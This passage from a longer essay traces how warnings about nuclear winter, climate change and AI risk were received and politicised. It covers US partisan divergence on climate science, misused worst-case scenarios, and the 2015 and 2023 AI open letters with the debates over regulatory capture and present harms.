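Two American weapons laboratories have since reached different conclusions about how a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would affect the climate. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos used the same war scenario and climate model as an earlier study that had found cooling of up to 1.6 °C, but simulated the fires in more detail. Much less smoke rose high into the atmosphere, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. Scientists from the earlier study replied that the simulated fire was not typical of how densely populated cities would burn. In 2020, a team at Lawrence Livermore found a larger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier study had predicted. The dispute is mostly about how much there is to burn in a modern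 city and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in wind from all sides.

Scouras and colleagues conclude that nuclear winter could be the most severe consequence of nuclear war, but that the science remains very uncertain. They argue that officials lost interest mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because the policy proposals were impractical and the science was mixed with politics. They note that recent authors still mix the two by ending scientific papers with calls to abolish nuclear weapons.

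Congress ordered a new assessment in 2021, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found that the fires could significantly disrupt the climate, but it did no modelling of its own and did not predict how much cooling any particular war would cause. It said that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Past city fires may be a poor guide to how modern cities would burn, and little is known about how rubble burns or how much soot rain would remove.

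The committee also criticised the scenarios in earlier research. Many studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has, and some had assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals, when about half is more likely. It proposed four baseline scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. At the launch, the Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes scientists as divided. To narrow the disagreement, the National Academies want American government agencies to support projects that systematically compare the competing models.

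## Climate change from 1988: how a scientific warning came to divide political parties

Global warming became a national political issue in the United States on 23 June 1988. James Hansen, who directed NASA's climate research institute in New York, told a Senate committee he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation, and attributed it to carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. Senator Timothy Wirth, who had taken up nuclear winter as a congressman, helped arrange the hearing.

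Many climate scientists accepted Hansen's physics but thought he had claimed too much certainty. Later in 1988, two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research for governments and does none of its own. Its first report, in 1990, was more cautious than Hansen. It said that the warming so far was consistent with climate models but could also be natural variation, and that scientists were unlikely to firmly detect the human effect for a decade or more.

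Concern about climate change did not yet divide the parties. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president in 1988, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and as president he signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. Senators from both parties also united in opposition in 1997, when they voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from limits on emissions or seriously harmed the American economy.

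### The Marshall Institute and the case for doubt

Some of the earliest organised opposition to climate science came from people who had supported missile defence. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell the story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Three physicists, Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to answer scientists who opposed Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Jastrow had also founded the NASA institute that Hansen later directed. Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, was a cousin of Russell Seitz, the critic of the TTAPS study. As the Cold War ended, the Marshall Institute turned to the environment. In 1989 it published a report attributing much of the warming to the sun, and Nierenberg presented the argument to White House staff.

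The New Yorker's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017) also connects the disputes over nuclear winter and climate change. Fred Singer, for example, complained in the 1980s that the theory of nuclear winter relied too heavily on predictive models, and he later accused climate scientists of alarmism.

Oreskes and Conway attribute this continuity to ideology, arguing that the founders were committed anti-communists who came to see environmental regulation as a step towards state control. The same few people appeared in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate, which is good evidence of a shared political motive. But each scientific objection still has to be judged on the evidence available at the time. In 1989 a scientist could reasonably doubt that humans had caused the warming. By 1995 such doubt was harder to defend, because the IPCC had concluded that the balance of evidence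 suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate. Frederick Seitz then accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting its review process. Ben Santer, the lead author of the disputed chapter, had revised the text after a meeting with government delegates. Santer and his colleagues replied that the IPCC's rules required them to take account of the comments they had received.

Republican strategists adopted the argument from uncertainty. In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz warned the party that voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled. He advised Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate", but acknowledged that the scientific debate was closing against them. The memo is a documented example of what Baum calls politicised scepticism. In 2019 Luntz told senators that he had been wrong and asked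 people to stop using the memo.

Luntz also advised Republicans to stress their commitment to "sound science". James Inhofe, a Republican senator, called global warming a hoax in a 2003 speech. Demeritt (2006) notes that in the same speech Inhofe promised to make decisions "not on a political agenda, but on sound science". He used the authority of science in general to reject what most climate scientists had concluded.

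### Democrats take the lead, and the parties separate

Meanwhile, the warning became most closely associated with Democrats. Al Gore, who had chaired hearings on the environmental effects of nuclear war in 1982, published a best-selling book on the environment in 1992. As vice-president he helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, and in 2006 he presented the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Gore probably did more than any other American politician to publicise the science, and he also gave Republicans a familiar opponent to associate with it.

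Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration's publicity campaign in autumn 1997, ahead of the Kyoto conference. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Some Republican politicians still supported limiting emissions. John McCain sponsored a bill to cap them in 2003 and proposed a similar policy when he ran for president in 2008. Such support became rare after 2009, when House Democrats passed a bill to cap emissions and conservative groups organised against it.

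Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives the results of a poll from March 2026, with some comparisons back to 2001:

| Share who say that | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming (2001) | 72% | 59% | 52% |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming (2026) | 90% | 65% | 28% |
| The effects of warming have already begun (2026) | 82% | 66% | 28% |
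| Warming will threaten their own way of life (2026) | 68% | 47% | 12% |
| The news exaggerates how serious it is (2026) | 3% | 30% | 71% |

The gap between the parties on the cause of warming grew from 20 points to 62. The Democratic figure rose 18 points and the Republican figure fell 24, so an explanation that covers only Republicans is incomplete. The parties also diverged on how much they worry. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about warming. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, with a Republican low of 6% in 2026.

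The parties are also divided on policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a Pew survey from the same month, in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. The gap has never been below 51 points in the decade Pew has asked the question.

In a 2011 paper, the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap used Gallup's data to study the first part of this change. They found that the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought warming had begun widened by about 30 percentage points from 2001 to 2010. Better-educated Democrats were more likely to accept the science, but among Republicans the relationship was weak or negative. This pattern is hard to explain if the parties disagreed only because some voters had not heard the evidence.

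### Did Republican voters react against Democrats?

Oreskes and Conway emphasise organised efforts to spread doubt. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) tested another explanation, that Republican voters became more sceptical because they saw Democratic leaders endorse the science. Political scientists call this taking an out-group cue, which means opposing a position because the other side's elites support it.

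Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly measure going back to 1986. They used a computer to classify news coverage and estimate how often Americans would have met messages from each party and other possible influences. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on the effect of party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

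The polls and news data cover a long period, so Merkley and Stecula could test several explanations against the same changes in opinion. But they cannot fully separate the effect of what Democrats said from the effect of the events that prompted it. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that politicians adapt what they say about climate to news stories and outside events. In 2009, for example, Democrats were promoting their emissions bill during a recession while conservative broadcasters attacked it. These things happened at the same time, and any of them could have made Republicans more sceptical.

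National averages also don't show whether people changed their views or their party. If a Democrat who doubts the science becomes a Republican, scepticism among Republicans rises even though nobody has changed their mind about the climate. A think tank that the news rarely names can still influence voters through the politicians and commentators who repeat its arguments.

An experiment gives better evidence of cause because each participant is assigned a message at random. However, these participants already knew where the parties stood. Their reactions indicate that party cues can affect opinion in a country that is already polarised, but do not explain how the country became polarised in the 1990s.

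Other evidence supports the broader claim that voters follow politicians on climate change. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Tesler found similar effects of political rhetoric in an experiment and in comparisons across periods and countries. His results do not settle whether conservatives were mainly following their own leaders or reacting against their opponents.

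If Merkley and Stecula are right, the politicians who did most to spread the warning also made it less credible to the other party's voters. This does not prove that they should have stayed silent, since they may also have helped to raise concern among Democrats. The finding applies to politicians, and other researchers have separately tested how advocating policies affects scientists' credibility.

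### "Twelve years left"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on global warming of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Two of its findings involved the year 2030:

- If warming continued at its current rate, it would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, which was 12 to 34 years away.
- In scenarios that kept warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050.

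One is a temperature forecast, and the other describes how to meet a target. Neither means that a global catastrophe will begin in 2030 or that cutting emissions after that date would be useless.

Campaigners did not invent the 12-year figure. Oxford Martin School's *Keeping global warming to 1.5°C will require drastic change* (2018), a notice from the day of publication, accurately stated that warming could pass 1.5 °C "as soon as 12 years from now". The qualification soon disappeared. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) describes how the activist Greta Thunberg and the protest group Extinction Rebellion used the 12-year slogan. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, said in January 2019 that "the world is gonna end in 12 years" if people did not address climate change. She later mocked critics for taking her literally, but other people, including children,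 did take such slogans literally.

Allen (2019), one of the report's lead authors, supported the school strikes in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, but asked campaigners to stop predicting a global disaster in 2030. He wrote that bad things were already happening and every half a degree mattered, but that the IPCC had not drawn a boundary at 1.5 °C "beyond which lie climate dragons". A colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after hearing that civilisation might not survive long enough for her to have children. Allen also knew that correcting the slogan was risky, because opponents seized on such criticism to dismiss the whole issue.

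Diplomats simplified the report too. During the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, Allen's *"1.5 °C by 2100" in the draft decision text* (2021) objected to a sentence in the draft agreement that said limiting warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 required a 45% cut in emissions by 2030. Delegates had heard that the IPCC report supported this, but the IPCC had given that figure for scenarios in which warming exceeds 1.5 °C only slightly or not at all. A limit that applies only in 2100 also allows temperatures to rise well above 1.5 °C first and then fall.

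According to Future Earth, an article in *Scientific American* warned in July 2019 that sceptics would use the deadline against the science if 2030 arrived without disaster. Conservative commentators did not wait until 2030 to add the slogan to lists of environmental predictions that had failed since the 1960s. In January 2020 Donald Trump urged an audience in Davos to reject "the perennial prophets of doom", and in 2026 he compared fears of AI with global warming. The slogan has not yet failed, because 2030 has not arrived. More importantly, people who attribute it to the IPCC hold scientists responsible for a prediction that one of the report's lead authors publicly rejected.

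### Worst cases presented as forecasts

In 1988 James Hansen published three projections of global warming and described the middle one as the most plausible. Ten years later Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who thought the danger exaggerated, showed Congress only the highest one and said the forecast had failed.

People on both sides misused a later worst-case scenario, RCP8.5. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that researchers published it in 2011 to explore a future with no climate policy and very high emissions. It was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, and implied about 4.3 °C of warming by the end of the century. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of such scenarios, told them that it had "never been a likely outcome". Some research papers nonetheless called it "business as usual", which suggested that it would happen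 if governments did nothing.

Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then levelled off. In April 2026 van Vuuren and colleagues published a new set of scenarios without such high emissions, which they now considered implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. On 16 May Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. As McSweeney and colleagues point out, the IPCC does not produce these scenarios and had made no such admission. The new high scenario still reaches about 3.3 °C of warming by 2100. The new set also drops the most optimistic futures, and none of its scenarios keeps warming to 1.5 °C without a significant overshoot.

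Trump's administration had a valid complaint about how people had used RCP8.5. A 2025 executive order stated that it was misleading to present the scenario as likely, and van Vuuren agrees. Climate scientists had already made the same criticism. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) note that the new study cites their 2020 paper in *Nature*. But the scenario became implausible partly because governments adopted climate policies and companies made renewable energy cheaper. When people act on a warning and avoid the worst outcome, the warning can look exaggerated afterwards.

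### Evidence that climate scientists understate the danger

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared the IPCC's projections with what happened, relying mainly on earlier reviews. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic melted faster than the models predicted. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. Its temperature projections were broadly accurate, except for those in the 1990 report, which were too high.

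Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unsurprising one. In 2007, for example, the IPCC did not trust its models of how quickly the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea, so it left possible acceleration out of its figures. It projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

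Fear of attack can reinforce this caution. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had found the chemicals that destroy ozone, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared that spring, though one did open in 2011. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

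Critics cite a quotation from Stephen Schneider, who had worked on nuclear winter, as proof of deliberate exaggeration. He wrote that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. The full passage describes a conflict between the demands of science and those of the media. In it, Schneider wrote that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

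The evidence for a general bias toward underestimation is suggestive but limited. The reviews cover few forecasts and use much of the same data, and one of the four authors, Michael Oppenheimer, was a long-standing contributor to the IPCC. The reviews also predate the levelling off of emissions, and they counted the earlier rapid growth as a sign that scientists had underestimated the problem. The records for sea level and Arctic ice are stronger evidence, and they do not support the charge that scientists systematically exaggerate. A voter who trusts the IPCC less because of "twelve years left" is correcting for an error that the IPCC did not make, and may be discounting forecasts that already understate the problem.

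### Why more research did not settle the argument

As the evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger, American parties moved further apart. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, the science policy scholar Sarewitz (2004) argued that research can deepen a political dispute even when scientists do their work well, because nature is so complex that each side can find sound facts to support what it already wants. He called this an "excess of objectivity".

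Someone who wants to cut emissions can cite climate models in which warming makes extreme weather worse. An opponent of cuts can cite research showing that losses from storms have risen mainly because more people and property are in their path. Both findings may be true, but neither determines how much a country should spend on cutting emissions or protecting its coasts.

Sarewitz added that scientists' training affects which risks they notice. Oceanographers once proposed measuring ocean warming by sending sound through the water, but biologists feared the sound would harm whales. An expert review could not determine whether it would. The oceanographers took this uncertainty as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objections.

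More research can also increase uncertainty. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed American site for nuclear waste, government scientists estimated for about a decade that 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock. After outside reviewers pressed for a tunnel, tests inside it suggested much faster flow, and independent experts then estimated 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

Sarewitz contrasted such disputes with the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida by an official margin of 537 votes, while more than 175,000 ballots went uncounted because they seemed to show no choice or more than one. A later newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for judging ballots. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days, although scientists could have studied the ballots for years, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the process.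 Sarewitz therefore wanted politicians to argue openly about values before asking scientists to help achieve agreed goals. He suggested a "quiet period" in heated controversies, during which anyone making a scientific claim in public debate would also have to declare their values and interests.

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, agreed with Sarewitz that science cannot dictate policy. But they found the quiet period inconsistent with the rest of his argument, because he had shown that values influence research and then proposed to deal with values separately from facts. They preferred that scientists publicly discuss the limits and assumptions of their advice.

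A stronger reply is that the facts available to each side are not equally good, and that research can remove the weaker ones. Sarewitz cited satellite data that showed less warming than ground thermometers, which gave "contrarians" a credible objection. Within two years, scientists found errors in the satellite and balloon records that accounted for most of the difference. Sarewitz also noted that the IPCC's estimate of warming from doubled carbon dioxide had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5 °C for more than two decades. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C.

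Sarewitz had predicted that resolving the satellite discrepancy would not resolve the political dispute, and the polls support him. But his theory explains only how each party could find facts that suited it, not why Democrats and Republicans, whose views had been fairly close, came to choose different ones. The research on party cues explains that better.

Governments signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer after scientists warned about them, which is the hardest case for Sarewitz's argument. He replied that scientists had identified a single main cause, diplomats were already willing to act, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed substitutes. In his view, science contributed to the treaty but did not produce it alone.

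### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate scientists warned about a trend that instruments record, so anyone can compare their old projections with later temperatures and sea levels, as Brysse and colleagues did. AI researchers can measure how capable their systems are, but they have no similar record of the chance that people will lose control of them. Their forecasts of catastrophe are therefore much harder to check while there is still time to act.

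Climate scientists came to agree overwhelmingly that human activity causes global warming. A politician who looked for a dissenting expert had to choose from a small minority, and a journalist who gave both sides equal space misrepresented the field. AI experts are far more divided about catastrophic risk, so giving both sides equal space may represent their views fairly.

Finally, climate scientists did not sell coal or oil. Opponents accused them of exaggerating to win research grants and attention, while companies with a product to protect often paid for campaigns that cast doubt on the science. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who run the companies building it, so critics have more reason to ask about their motives.

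## 2014 to 2023: AI researchers' open letters and the first accusations of self-interest

Warnings about AI reached a wide public in 2014. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues wrote in the British newspaper the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In October, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

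The first large open letter was much milder. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January 2015 for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction. It recommends more research on making AI reliable and useful, and sums up the goal as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hawking, Musk and Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and the founders of DeepMind. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed the letter, whose call for more research did not threaten anyone's business.

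At this stage, critics mostly ridiculed the people who warned about AI. In early 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave Musk, Hawking and other "alarmists" its mock Luddite award, named after the English workers who smashed machines. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that the journal *Nature* responded with an editorial defending their "legitimate concerns". In 2023 *Nature* took a very different position.

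In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how AI could lead to human extinction and which technical research might prevent it. They thought the AI of the time was too limited to threaten humanity, but they listed several social conditions that could make a later catastrophe more likely. One was that people might become unable to discuss the danger well enough to deal with it.

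Critch and Krueger gave politicisation as one possible cause, meaning that arguments for or against the danger could become tightly linked to political ideologies, as had happened with climate change. Another was alarmism, because people would stop listening if too many fears turned out to be unreasonable. They also cited evidence that climate scientists understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, so guarding against either alarmism or understatement may worsen the other. They had no technical remedy, but suggested watching whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their honest views and whether the public and the experts agree.

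### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, this time with a demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) begins with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The drafters asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs, or replace humans altogether. They gave no probabilities. Their remedies were specific:

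- All AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders can verify.
- If the labs do not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
- During the pause, labs and independent experts should write shared safety rules, and outside experts should audit compliance.
- Governments should set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

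Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, and that not every signatory agreed with all of it. Pranksters had also added false names before publication.

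Musk was the first signatory suspected of self-interest. His foundation was a major donor to the institute, and soon after the letter appeared, the press reported that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT. A pause on systems beyond GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while others worked to catch up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called this theory "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk did have a commercial interest in delaying OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his signature but not those of Bengio and Russell, who were not building rival companies.

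Others quickly used the letter for their own purposes. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, cited it when urging governments to adopt its existing AI ethics principles, which the Future of Life Institute welcomed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF and backed by Google and other technology companies, warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). The institute replied that six months was too short for another country to catch up, and that no one wins by building a system that can't be controlled.

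Some of the experts the letter cited also objected. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper co-written by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI" and ignored existing harms. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the footnote also cites, said AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

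Tegmark answered that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is a reasonable rule, but the *Stochastic Parrots* citation does not meet it. The sentence concerns AI with human-competitive intelligence, while *Stochastic Parrots* had argued that language models string words together without understanding them. Dori-Hacohen's work was a closer match because it treated AI as a contributor to existential risk. Both citations look like honest appropriation, since the drafters used real research on real dangers to support a conclusion that the researchers rejected.

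### Hinton, Altman and the extinction statement

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, jointly with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. He said it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI, and that machines might surpass people much sooner than he had once expected. He had not signed the March letter, and called a pause unrealistic in an interview that week. He said it was easy to recommend burning less carbon to address climate change, but he did not know what to recommend for AI.

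On 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety rules. He also proposed independent audits, and said the rules should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal supposed that Altman meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

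Two weeks later, on 30 May, a San Francisco nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and professors from Chinese universities among the signatories, as well as Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

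The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their fears. Their statement was a single sentence, which left little to disagree about, but even the press release went beyond it. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That compared the size of the two risks, while the signatories had compared how much priority they deserve.

| Text | Danger | Remedy | Signatories |
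|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 letter | Unspecified "pitfalls" | More research | Academics, DeepMind's founders, Musk, LeCun, Huang |
| March 2023 letter | "Profound risks", including loss of control | A pause of at least six months, then regulation | Academics, Musk, heads of some smaller AI companies |
| May 2023 statement | Human extinction | None, beyond giving it global priority | Academics, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

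The leaders of the frontier labs signed the texts that asked for no sacrifice from their companies, but not the one that did. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the day after the statement, argued that if industry leaders believed their present or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

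The statement does not mention present systems, so people could sign it while expecting the danger to come later. A lab's leaders may also think that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. The Future of Life Institute guessed that the labs would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to start one. But a lab can use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything it does, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is sincere.

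The pause letter proposed a specific remedy, which gave critics more to question. Mitchell asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute answered that governments could measure the computing power used in training. Anyone could also see that no lab announced a pause. The May statement proposed no specific action, so nobody could check compliance with it. Supporters of licences, treaties, safety research or a national race could all cite it, and it gave no basis for saying which of these went too far.

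### The accusation of regulatory capture

After Altman's testimony, the accusation of regulatory capture had a specific target. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen likened chief executives to the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, saying they wanted a government-protected cartel that would shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. He compared this with the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Politicians had presented those reforms as a cure for banks that were too big to fail, but the largest banks had since grown larger. Andreessen added that people paid salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too.

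Andrew Ng, who had led Google's and Baidu's AI teams, objected in March that a government pause would be "anti-competitive". In October he said that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He argued that if they succeeded, a few companies would control everyone's access to AI, which would be a real catastrophe.

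Even with low fees, a licence that is merely inconvenient for OpenAI could make open release impossible. A licensing system needs a holder who answers for the model and can lose permission to run it, but once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. The companies also had a reason to want this. Michael Bennett, an AI researcher writing in The Conversation, pointed to a memo, apparently leaked from Google, whose writer warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Mostaque said that licences "are a kinda moat". He had signed the March letter, so he was objecting to licensing, not to all restrictions.

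Like Andreessen, Ng and LeCun also had interests in the debate. Ng invested in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving its models away to weaken its competitors' hold on the market. Altman had also asked to exempt small and open projects, though a fixed threshold would cover them as they improved. His proposal would probably have favoured OpenAI over open-source developers, but Congress passed no licensing law in 2023, so the accusation at that point concerned a policy that companies might obtain. The companies' later lobbying records are better evidence of what they wanted.

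### The distraction thesis

Other critics wanted more regulation and thought talk of extinction was getting in its way. They argued that governments and newspapers can attend to only so many problems at once, and that if they focus on machines that may exist one day, they have less attention for people arrested because of a faulty face match or denied housing by an algorithm. When Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two scholars of technology at Oxford, replied that experts had been describing such harms for years, and asked readers to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, also noted that some people warning about AI were investing heavily in it.

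In June, Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes people who study or suffer present harms.

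Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru, developed the argument with Bender in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They complained that executives had met President Biden in summer 2023 and made "toothless" voluntary promises with hints of apocalyptic threats. They wanted policymakers to rely on independent research into wage theft, surveillance and discrimination. They also dismissed language models as unable to reason, comparing them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. Progress in AI has since made that comparison outdated, but their examples of present harm do not depend on the comparison.

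Two later versions appear in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. A longtermist can multiply a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, as Sagan did with his 500 trillion, and no present injustice will ever outweigh the result. They therefore argue that the common suggestion to work on both kinds of risk fails as long as one side's method always ranks its own concern first. They add that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

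This is a good objection to longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Someone who cares a great deal about present harms might still want governments to spend a good deal on preventing extinction.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, finds that AI companies reversed the tobacco industry's method by talking about future harm, whereas cigarette makers asked for more research on present harm. Baum had allowed for both possibilities in 2018. Kayser-Bril says that American and European policy documents did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks before 2023, and that the president of the European Commission adopted the language of extinction in September 2023.

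Official language did change, but Kayser-Bril's account has errors that matter to its argument. It attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the Center for AI Safety published it and most of the signatories ran no AI company. A White House report had also mentioned the possibility of human extinction in October 2016, and concluded that it should have little influence on current policy. Officials therefore already knew of the idea, but took it more seriously by 2023. The sudden progress of AI, the number of scientists who had signed and the companies' own efforts could each help explain why.

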